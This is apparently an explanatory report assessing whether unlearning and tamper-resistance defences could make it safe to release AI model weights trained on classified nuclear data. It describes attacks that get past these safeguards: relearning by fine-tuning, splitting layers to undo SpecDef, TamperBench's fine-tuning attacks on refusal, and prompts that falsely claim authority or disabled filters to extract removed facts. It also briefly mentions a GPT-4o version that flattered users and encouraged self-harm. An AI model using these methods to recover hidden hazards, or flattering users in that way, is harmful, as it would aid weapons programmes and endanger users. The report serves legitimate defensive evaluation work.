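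I doubt that the filtered model learned much dangerous biology in those 126 steps. Training on a few hundred questions can't teach a model the answers to 255 others unless the two sets overlap heavily. It seems more likely that the model learned how to take this exam and made better use of the general biology that the filter left in. Its score before any attack also suggests this. It got 40.8%, far above chance, although O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had scored at about chance when the answer options weren't shown. This experiment can't rule out another explanation, which is that the filter leaked.

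Batch size also affected the result. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. When Rosati and colleagues kept that rate but used much larger batches, it passed 60% in around 200 steps. They suspect that filtering leaves a model with a misleading training signal, which larger batches average out. But larger batches also show the model more questions per step (up to 160 instead of six, if a step means one change to the weights), so it may have improved faster just because it saw more questions.

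The most useful comparison would have been with the same model trained on unfiltered data. Deep Ignorance models are not versions of Llama, so the 10 steps Llama took are a poor baseline for them. Without the unfiltered model, it is impossible to tell how much of the delay came from filtering.

### How curvature sets the speed of fine-tuning

Most of the defences in the table came from trial and error. Rosati and colleagues wanted a theory of why any of them should slow an attacker down, and started from a standard result about optimization. For well-behaved losses, the best method that uses only gradients is sure to get within ε of the lowest loss once

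$$\text{steps} \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

Here θ₀ denotes the starting weights, θ* the weights the attacker is trying to reach, and L the maximum curvature of the loss. A defender can try to increase L or the distance between θ₀ and θ*.

They doubt that distance will help much, because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for almost any task. Siddiqui and colleagues' evidence that distance helps came only from small image classifiers. A third idea is to leave the model in a local minimum that training can't escape. Such minima seem to be rare in large networks, and adding noise to the training can free a model from one, so curvature is the remaining option.

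Curvature matters because it limits the learning rate. As with the two-weight network in the discussion of TAR, one step at learning rate η near the bottom of a valley multiplies the remaining error along a direction by

$$1 - \eta h$$

where h is the curvature in that direction, so ηh has to stay below 2. Suppose the steepest direction has a curvature of one million. The learning rate then has to stay below two millionths. Along a gentler direction with a curvature of 1, a rate of one millionth removes only a millionth of the error per step, and it takes about 693,000 steps to halve it. Updates that small may also disappear when the computer rounds the weights.

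To raise the curvature on purpose, a defender needs a handle on it. A layer's weight matrix stretches the list of numbers it receives by different amounts in different directions, and these stretch factors are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues proved that a single weight matrix W can set a minimum for the curvature H of the whole loss:

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\,\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2$$

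σ₁ is the largest singular value. A and C stand for what the rest of the network contributes, r₁ and r₂ pick out one singular value of each, and the cosines measure how well the matrices line up. If the other factors stay the same, making W's largest singular value a thousand times bigger makes the minimum a thousand times higher. In tests on tiny networks the bound always held, although the true curvature was often about twice the minimum or more.

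### SpecDef

Enlarging a weight matrix would normally ruin the model. SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, avoids this by adding a second layer that shrinks everything back. It writes a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. Then it multiplies the largest singular values by a number α, which gives a new list Σ̃, and replaces the one layer with two:

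$$W = \big(U\,\Sigma\,\tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}\,U^{\top}\big)\big(U\,\tilde{\Sigma}\,V^{\top}\big)$$

The product is the original matrix, so the model's outputs don't change apart from rounding.

For example, a single weight of 3 can be replaced by two weights applied in sequence, 3,000 and 0.001, and the output is still three times the input. But if a training step adds 0.001 to the second weight, the output doubles. SpecDef makes this kind of imbalance so extreme that no learning rate suits the whole model.

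In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama model already unlearned with ELM, another of the ten defences. They altered 25 singular values in each of five layers. With α at 10,000, every fine-tuning run broke the model within about ten steps, at all five learning rates. Its WMDP score ended below 20%, worse than guessing. Before fine-tuning, the protected model scored within about one point of the original on general exams, even with α at one billion.

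They count a broken model as a win for the defender, although the attacker can start again from a fresh copy.

SpecDef also withstood three training methods that take curvature into account, but its protection depends on how high α is set. In an experiment on an image generator that had unlearned Van Gogh's style, an attacker using a very low learning rate restored the style about as well as in an unprotected model when α was 10,000. With α at one billion, the attack failed at every learning rate tested.

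Applying SpecDef weakly helps an attacker, because a moderate increase in curvature speeds up training. Rosati and colleagues used this effect to attack the older defences. RMU, RepNoise and NPO had each kept the score below 60% for 510 steps at a low learning rate. After a tenfold increase in the singular values of 20 layers, RMU and RepNoise failed in about 25 steps and NPO in 73. TAR resisted the attack better, with an average score of only 51% and at least one run that broke the model.

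SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing a model's weights. It makes the model harder to train but doesn't remove any knowledge that unlearning has left in the weights.

### What it costs to undo

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognizes SpecDef's extra layers can multiply each pair of matrices together and get the original back, just as 3,000 times 0.001 is 3. They didn't try to build a version that might hide the compensation from attackers, because they had proved that it wouldn't be secure either.

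The attacker can use the defender's own trick in reverse and split one steep layer into several gentler ones. Let M be the largest singular value of any layer in a network with n layers. To bring it down to

$$M^{1/k}$$

the attacker has to insert at most (k − 1)n extra layers. The reason is simple. If k matrices have to stretch a list by M between them, the largest of their stretch factors is as small as possible when they share the work equally, and then each one stretches by the k-th root of M.

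In a 30-layer network with M at one million, setting k = 3 lowers the largest singular value to 100, and the attacker adds at most 60 layers, which makes the network three times as deep. If the defender raises M a millionfold, to one trillion, the attacker can get back to 100 with k = 6 and at most 150 extra layers, which makes the network only twice as deep as it was with k = 3.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on one altered layer of the Llama model. The table shows how many steps the attack then took to reach 60%.

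| Extra layers added by the attacker | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | model broke | model broke | model broke |
| 1 | 130 | model broke | model broke |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | model broke |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The results follow the theorem closely. Splitting had reduced the multiplier to about 316 or less per layer in the runs that worked, but the multiplier was still 1,000 or more in the runs that broke the model.

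Undoing the defence takes more memory and time when the defence covers every layer. On a small model that originally had 360 million weights, the attacker needed a network about four times as large with α at 100,000 and about ten times as large with α at 10 million. At the higher setting, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which still fits on a good gaming graphics card.

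For a model with eight billion weights, a tenfold increase would mean fine-tuning a network of 80 billion weights or more. That would put off most hobbyists, but a government wouldn't find it hard. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such an increase would not stop a state developing weapons.

### Which defences the theorem covers

The theorem applies to defences that slow fine-tuning by increasing the curvature of the loss. A second theorem in the paper extends this class beyond SpecDef. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network other than the weight matrices don't stretch their inputs much, which is roughly true of ordinary language models. Then only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Any defence that relies on unlimited curvature therefore has to enlarge singular values somewhere, and an attacker who understands this can split the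 layers and reduce those values.

Rosati and colleagues sometimes claim in the main text that any method that lengthens harmful training is open to this attack, but they are more careful in the appendix. There they report that the singular values of the older defended models were almost the same as in ordinary Llama, with none above about 15. Methods like RMU, TAR and NPO seem to put the model in a region where the loss on the hazardous task is unusually flat, so each training step achieves little. Because they don't work by making the loss steeper, the theorem doesn't rule them out as a class, and the evidence against them is that they failed in the experiments.

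The theorem also doesn't cover defences that take information out of the model. Filtering and distillation into a randomly initialised network don't depend on slow training. If an attacker restored normal training speed to a model that had never seen a secret, the result would be an ordinary model that still lacked the secret. CIR and MCU fall outside the theorem too, since they aim to change the directions that facts don't share, and they would need separate tests.

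According to the proof, a laboratory whose unlearned model still holds some weapons knowledge can't rely on steepness to make fine-tuning impossibly slow. The attacker's work grows much more slowly than the defender's multiplier. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking outside training, for example at hardware that runs only approved software or encryption that lets people use a model without reading its weights. In either case, the laboratory would no longer be releasing ordinary open weights.

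### TamperBench

Trying five learning rates changed the verdict on most of the ten defences, and an attacker can vary much more than the learning rate. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a public toolkit that automatically searches for the most effective attack settings. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each pair of attack and model.

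TamperBench's published results measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Another AI model grades each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complies. The toolkit could also test models that lack hazardous knowledge, but Hossain and colleagues haven't done that yet. Their results are only indirectly relevant to nuclear secrets, as evidence of how well defences withstand serious attacks.

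An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Without this rule, the search would sometimes have selected an attack that badly damaged the model's general abilities. Unrestricted fine-tuning made one Qwen model highly compliant, for example, but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, so its harmful advice would probably have been useless.

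Even with the rule, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. For 14 of the 21 models, the highest score came from fine-tuning on harmful answers with prompts that set the instruction to be helpful against the training to refuse. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as bad, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.84. Small trials on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave no sign that size improves resistance to these attacks.

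Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with a published defence. TAR was the only one that clearly lowered the worst score, by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model and around 10% for guessing. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also included code for seven defences in the toolkit and applied each to three models. Most of the defences barely changed the average score after malicious attacks. Two nearly destroyed Llama's abilities, and the damaged models still complied with harmful requests.

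The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and data with only 2% harmful examples. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, no version of the two tuned defences got the score below 0.82. Such defences can at best prevent accidents, a use that Qi and colleagues had allowed for.

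Taking the best of 40 tries is a fair way to test refusal, because an attacker can see whether the model is complying and keep the best version. It is harder for an attacker to pick the best run when looking for an unknown secret. A laboratory that adapted TamperBench to its own secrets should still take the best of the 40, because it can't know in advance what clues an attacker will have.

### Recovery by prompting alone

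An attacker may not need to train the model. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tried to extract removed facts from unlearned models using only prompts. They presented the paper again in a Microsoft Research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 30, 2026).

Researchers trained a Llama model with three billion weights on the TOFU biographies and made it unlearn two of the 200 fictitious authors, using four different methods. A second AI model then wrote prompts in eight styles for each of 40 questions about the two authors. Some prompts invented an authority or claimed that the model's filters were off, and others rephrased the question. If a prompt failed, the program changed it and tried again.

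| Model | Share of tests in which facts leaked |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 87.5% |
| RMU | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 74.7% |
| NPO | 72.8% |

AltPO and SimNPO are later methods related to NPO. By these figures, unlearning had barely made the facts harder to get. Yet the same models had scored well on the standard TOFU measure, which compares an unlearned model with one that never saw the authors. SimNPO's score was 0.999 out of 1. The measure is the p-value of a statistical test, and with only 40 questions it can be high because there is too little data to detect a difference.

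Some of the leaks are convincing. The NPO model repeated, word for word, a long sentence about how the professions of an author's parents had shaped his writing, which it could not have produced by guessing. The paper's main example is weaker. The SimNPO model correctly gave Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, but a model not trained on facts about him might well have given the same answer from his name.

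The percentages are probably too high. A third AI model acted as judge, scoring from 0 to 1 how much of the right answer each reply gave away, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. They were a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the reply 0.739, perhaps because the sentence had the same structure as the correct answer.

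Gupta and colleagues didn't run the same prompts on a model that had never seen the biographies, a control that would settle this question. If such a model also "leaked" in half the tests, the 73% for NPO would mean something quite different. Their search also relied on the answer key, since the judge's score determined when the program tried again.

They also asked the questions in seven other languages, without any tricks, and found leaks in only 2.95% of the replies. They measured these leaks differently, by how many words a reply shared with the right answer, so the figure isn't comparable with the others. In six of the seven languages, the rate was the same for all four methods, which suggests it depended more on the questions than on the unlearning.

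Other researchers have recovered knowledge without training the model, by looking at its internal probabilities or adjusting its activity. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by Anthropic, 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the cybersecurity questions they had answered correctly before.

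## Whether the evidence could support declassifying a model's weights

Suppose a weapons laboratory has trained a model on classified files, applied the best unlearning method it can find, and wants to publish the weights. The Energy Department could declassify the facts in those files, which would make unlearning unnecessary. Otherwise, an official would have to determine that the weights no longer contain the secrets. The regulation on nuclear secrets, the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), allows a document or file to lose its classification once it no longer "contains or reveals" classified information. The rule applies to matter in any physical form, which almost certainly includes a file of weights.

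This is close to Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, under which even an attacker with unlimited skill could learn nothing about a removed fact from the weights. The regulation's wording does not take into account how hard the secrets are to extract. The regulation also has a looser standard, "undue risk to the common defense and security", but it is for deciding whether the department may publish the information itself.

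Restricted Data has no expiry date either. Other classified information can become public automatically after a set time, but the regulation forbids this for anything that contains Restricted Data. An unlearning method would therefore have to hold up for as long as the secret matters. If each year brings a 10% chance that someone finds an attack that breaks the method, the chance that it survives 25 years is

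$$0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$$

The 10% figure is hypothetical and probably too favorable to the defender, since Qi and colleagues published their first attacks on TAR four months after it appeared.

An official who wrongly declassifies something through negligence can face sanctions, including criminal penalties in serious cases. Officials therefore have good reason to refuse declassification when the evidence is unclear.

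### The tests compared with what a release would need

The hardest attacker to defend against is a foreign government that wants American secrets it doesn't have. It can use physicists and large computing centres, and keep trying for decades. Once the weights are released, nobody can withdraw them if a weakness turns up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models in this respect. In 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

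| | What a release decision would need | What researchers have mostly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A state with years to spare | A few dozen to about 10,000 training steps |
| Model | The sizes the laboratories use, up to 70 billion weights for Chandler | 8 billion weights or fewer |
| Removed material | Facts from weapons documents, many of them connected | Biology, cybersecurity, dates and invented people |
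| Questions | Open questions about designs and exact values | Multiple choice |
| Attacker's text | Open physics and engineering, plus the state's own files | Often the removed material itself, or most of it |
| Result | Whether any important secret comes back | The average score |

The 10,000-step attack on the filtered Deep Ignorance models takes about ten hours on one chip, so a state with 10,000 chips could run it nearly nine million times in a year. The state would presumably vary the attack each time, trying many more texts and methods than the 40 settings in TamperBench.

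Casper and colleagues list several changes to a model that can weaken its safeguards, including deleting some of its weights, merging it with another model, quantization and distillation. They report that nobody has yet studied these as attacks on tamper-resistant methods. In their assessment, the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

The lack of nuclear facts is harder to fix. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, reports in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that nuclear security experts told it that it is hard to make progress in assessing the risks without deep nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The forum turned to the security of nuclear facilities and materials instead.

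The government may have better tests that it keeps secret. In his 2024 directive on AI and national security, the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, President Biden told the Energy Department to develop ways of testing AI models for nuclear risks, including tests that use Restricted Data. But testing how much a model could help a weapons programme is different from testing whether it has lost what it learned from particular files.

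### What an attacker can do without the secrets

Many of the published tests are too hard on the defender in one respect, because they let the attacker train on the missing material, which a foreign government wouldn't have. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much a lack of training data limits attackers.

This makes the best unlearning results look more encouraging. After CIR and MCU were used to remove biology facts from a model, an attacker who trained it on four fifths of those facts recovered almost none of the others. An attacker who had none of the facts would probably recover even less, and would also struggle to tell a real secret from something the model made up.

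A country with its own nuclear weapons, though, has already worked out much of the same physics, so it could train the model on its own files in place of the four fifths. It might be looking for details of American weapons, including their weaknesses. A country trying to build its first weapon has less to train on but would gain more from each fact it recovered.

The model could also reveal a secret without stating it. A physicist who has narrowed a quantity down to a few values might learn something by seeing which one the model gives the highest probability. Most of the unlearned models in Anthropic's tests still usually ranked the right answer first. A state can also check a suspected answer with calculations or experiments that most other attackers couldn't carry out.

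If engineers have two possible approaches that would each take years to try, a single fact, such as which one the Americans abandoned, could save them most of that time.

Facts can also be sensitive in combination. The science underlying Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb was public, but in the 1979 court case over it, the government argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", as Zhang and Henderson recount. The nuclear regulation also covers matter that is classified because of what it brings together. A model that had lost every classified sentence might still encode which open papers belong together, and a test that checks held-out facts one at a time would not detect this.

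Narrow subjects may be especially hard to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude from research on data filtering that it can give durable protection when it leaves out a whole field of science, but not when it leaves out only a niche topic. A weapons laboratory would want to remove only a niche topic within physics.

### What a perfect score on 300 facts would show

Imagine that the laboratory removes 10,000 facts from a model, attacks it, and asks about 300 of them chosen at random. The attack recovers none. Assume that the facts are independent of one another and that nobody could guess the answers. If the attack can recover a share p of all the facts, the chance of seeing no recoveries among the 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

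$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

Even with a perfect score, an attacker could therefore recover about 1% of the facts, or up to 100 of the 10,000. These might well include some of the most important, since Hu and colleagues found that associations repeated often in the training data were the easiest to recover.

Multiple-choice questions would make the result weaker. With four options, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still get about 75 of the 300 right by guessing. Given the uncertainty in that score, a model that got 75 right could still know as many as 5.5% of the answers, or about 550 of the 10,000 facts.

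Connections between facts would weaken it further. Suppose the 300 facts fall into 30 equal groups, and relearning recovers either every fact in a group or none of them. The laboratory then has only 30 independent results, and even with open-ended questions the upper bound rises to 9.5%, or about 950 facts.

Asking more questions helps, but the last few facts are expensive to rule out. If exactly one of the 10,000 facts is recoverable, a random sample of n facts misses it with probability

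$$1 - \frac{n}{10{,}000}$$

To get this down to 5%, the laboratory would have to test 9,500 facts. It might as well test all of them, which would eliminate the sampling error. This is possible if the attack trains only on open texts, because all the removed facts are then held out. But the result would still hold only for the attacks the laboratory tried, and testing more facts can't show how well a model would resist attacks that haven't been invented yet.

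The list of facts must also be complete, which may be difficult. In 2026, staff from the Energy Department's laboratories attended a panel on using AI with classified data. Lee's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* describes decades of classified files that staff had tagged by hand, inconsistently or not at all. The rules on what counts as classified are often incomplete and vary between laboratories. If a secret is in an untagged file, the laboratory could leave it out of both the forget set and the test. Lee works for a technology company, ShorePoint, so he has some interest in stressing how much work the data needs, but the problem he describes is plausible for archives this old.

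### What official guidance covers

On March 30, 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the government's classification system, issued a notice on AI. ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such material. It advises agencies to consult their technology, security and classification staff before deciding what to allow on an AI system. The notice contains no test for deciding whether to release the weights of a model trained on classified information.

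The notice's categories wouldn't help much with such a decision either. ISOO calls an AI system "open" if it keeps adapting to new inputs and "closed" if its behaviour stays fixed until someone deliberately changes it, so a Llama model that anyone can download would count as closed.

The notice also doesn't cover Restricted Data, the legal category that includes nuclear weapons secrets. It rests on Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classified information, while Restricted Data falls under the Atomic Energy Act. Under the nuclear regulation, a senior Energy Department official decides whether the department can declassify and publish Restricted Data. The Defense Department shares the decision when the information mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. The regulation's definitions, last amended in 2023, don't mention AI models.

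More recent public documents don't appear to set a rule for declassifying weights either. ISOO issued notices up to November 4, 2026, on subjects such as security equipment and declassification appeals, but none of their titles mentions AI. In June, President Trump replaced the 2024 directive with a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers faster adoption, high-security computing facilities and accountability, but doesn't include such a rule.

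An executive order from the same month asks developers to share certain new models with the government before wider release, according to a summary by the law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order concerns commercial models nearing release, whereas a weapons laboratory would be asking to release a model that had learned secrets. A relevant test could still exist without being public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported in October that the administration had not published its AI framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

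Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets, and guidance on how to test for them. They were writing mainly about commercial and open-source developers, but a weapons laboratory would need much the same thresholds and guidance.

### Keeping the weights classified

Nobody seems to have published an argument about declassifying a weapons model after unlearning, so the possible policies are partly inferences from what people have said about similar cases.

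Present evidence most strongly supports refusing to release the weights. Shankar and colleagues found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may already put "a hard stop" to releasing certain capable models, because safeguards added after training are "fairly porous". The nuclear regulation also supports refusal, since a secret is still in the weights even if it is hard to extract.

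If the weights stay classified, the laboratory may not lose much, since it could release a model retrained without the classified files. That model would lack only whatever general skill the files would have added, and nobody has published a measurement of that skill.

A permanent ban would remove much of the reason to test newer methods on real weapons facts. A laboratory could run such tests on its own classified network without releasing anything, and the results would be far more informative than another WMDP score.

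### Releasing above a set cost of recovery

Another policy would be to release the weights once recovering the secrets would cost more than some set amount. This fits how many researchers think about open-weight models, although none of them has proposed it for nuclear secrets. According to Casper and colleagues, practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Qi and colleagues' comparison with the ratings of safes relies on the same idea.

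The government already relies on this kind of reasoning when it sends encrypted classified messages over public networks. The messages are safe only because breaking the encryption would take an impractical amount of computing. Cryptographers have spent decades trying to break the ciphers in use and have good estimates of the work involved. Unlearning has been studied for much less time, and attackers have broken many of its methods with a few minutes or hours of training.

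Applying a cost threshold also requires knowing the lowest price at which the hazardous knowledge could be recovered. A successful attack only sets an upper limit on that price, as with Maiwald and colleagues' $79 for the largest protein model. A failed attack provides little evidence about the lowest price, because a different attack might succeed cheaply.

A mathematical proof could establish the minimum effort needed to relearn the removed knowledge, but the SpecDef theorem favors the attacker. Distilling the model into a randomly initialized network comes closer to a guarantee, although some hazardous knowledge may still leak through the teacher's outputs.

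A threshold would make more sense for minor secrets than for major ones. The regulation has three levels for Restricted Data, from Confidential, where disclosure could pose an undue risk, to Top Secret, where it could cause exceptionally grave damage. An official might reasonably accept a small chance of revealing a few Confidential facts in exchange for a very useful scientific model, though this would probably require changing the rules. Agencies can ask for exemptions from the regulation's procedures, but the requirement that a file no longer contain or reveal secrets seems to be more than a procedure.

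There are also ways to share a model without handing over all of its weights in usable form. Casper and colleagues describe three, none of which is ready for this purpose:

- The laboratory could keep some layers on its own servers and let users run the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and researchers don't know how well larger ones would hold up.
- It could tie the model to specific secure hardware, which limits who can use it.
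- It could release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the laboratory has encrypted. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Chandler's 8-billion-weight version.

### Using the model only on cleared systems

The government plans to keep such models inside secure systems. NNSA has its new cloud for Secret/Restricted Data. The Pentagon takes the same approach in its plan to have AI companies train models on classified data, which MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* gives surveillance reports and battlefield assessments as examples of what the models would learn. Training would take place in accredited data centres, and the department would first test models on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. The department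 would remain the only owner of the training data, and company staff would see classified material only in rare cases and with a clearance.

This avoids publication, but some people who are allowed to use the model could get information from it that their clearance doesn't cover. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, said this could happen under the Pentagon's plans if the whole department uses one model, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

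Even officials with the right clearance are supposed to see only the secrets they need for their work. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives the example of an Iraq specialist who could ask an AI assistant for the real names of American agents in Asia. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," he told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the problem a Catch-22, since a model that learns too little can't do its job.

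One solution is a retrieval system, which keeps the secret documents in a separate library and passes the model only those the user is allowed to read. The model never trains on the documents, so its weights contain no secrets to remove. Raymond runs Unstructured, a company that sells part of such a system. Lee reports that the laboratories' panel discussed a similar design, in which a model never directly accesses the classified archive. This only works if someone has tagged the documents correctly.

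The weapons laboratories want to train models on their data anyway. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the Chandler project, told Sandia Lab News that commercial models often answer questions about the laboratories' work poorly because they were never trained on such data. The team still has to work out how to make a model understand the data without memorizing or repeating it.

Unlearning might be more useful on a cleared system than as preparation for releasing the weights. Users there can only type prompts, and the operator can record what they ask and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A laboratory could remove subjects that a group of users has no need to know. But Gupta and colleagues used prompts to extract supposedly removed facts from unlearned models, so unlearning could only be an extra precaution. It would probably be safer to train a separate adapter for each compartment on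 top of a public model and load only those a user is entitled to.

Lee writes that when several laboratories contribute classified data to one model, current rules don't settle who controls the model or who may use it.

Weights kept on a closed network could still be stolen. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that isolated nuclear weapons networks are not immune to cyberattacks and that unreleased model weights are an attractive target. A thief who copied the weights could attack them in private for years, just like someone who downloaded a public release. Unlearning could limit the damage if it removed secrets that the model's users didn't need, and a laboratory could do this without first proving that no trace of them remained.
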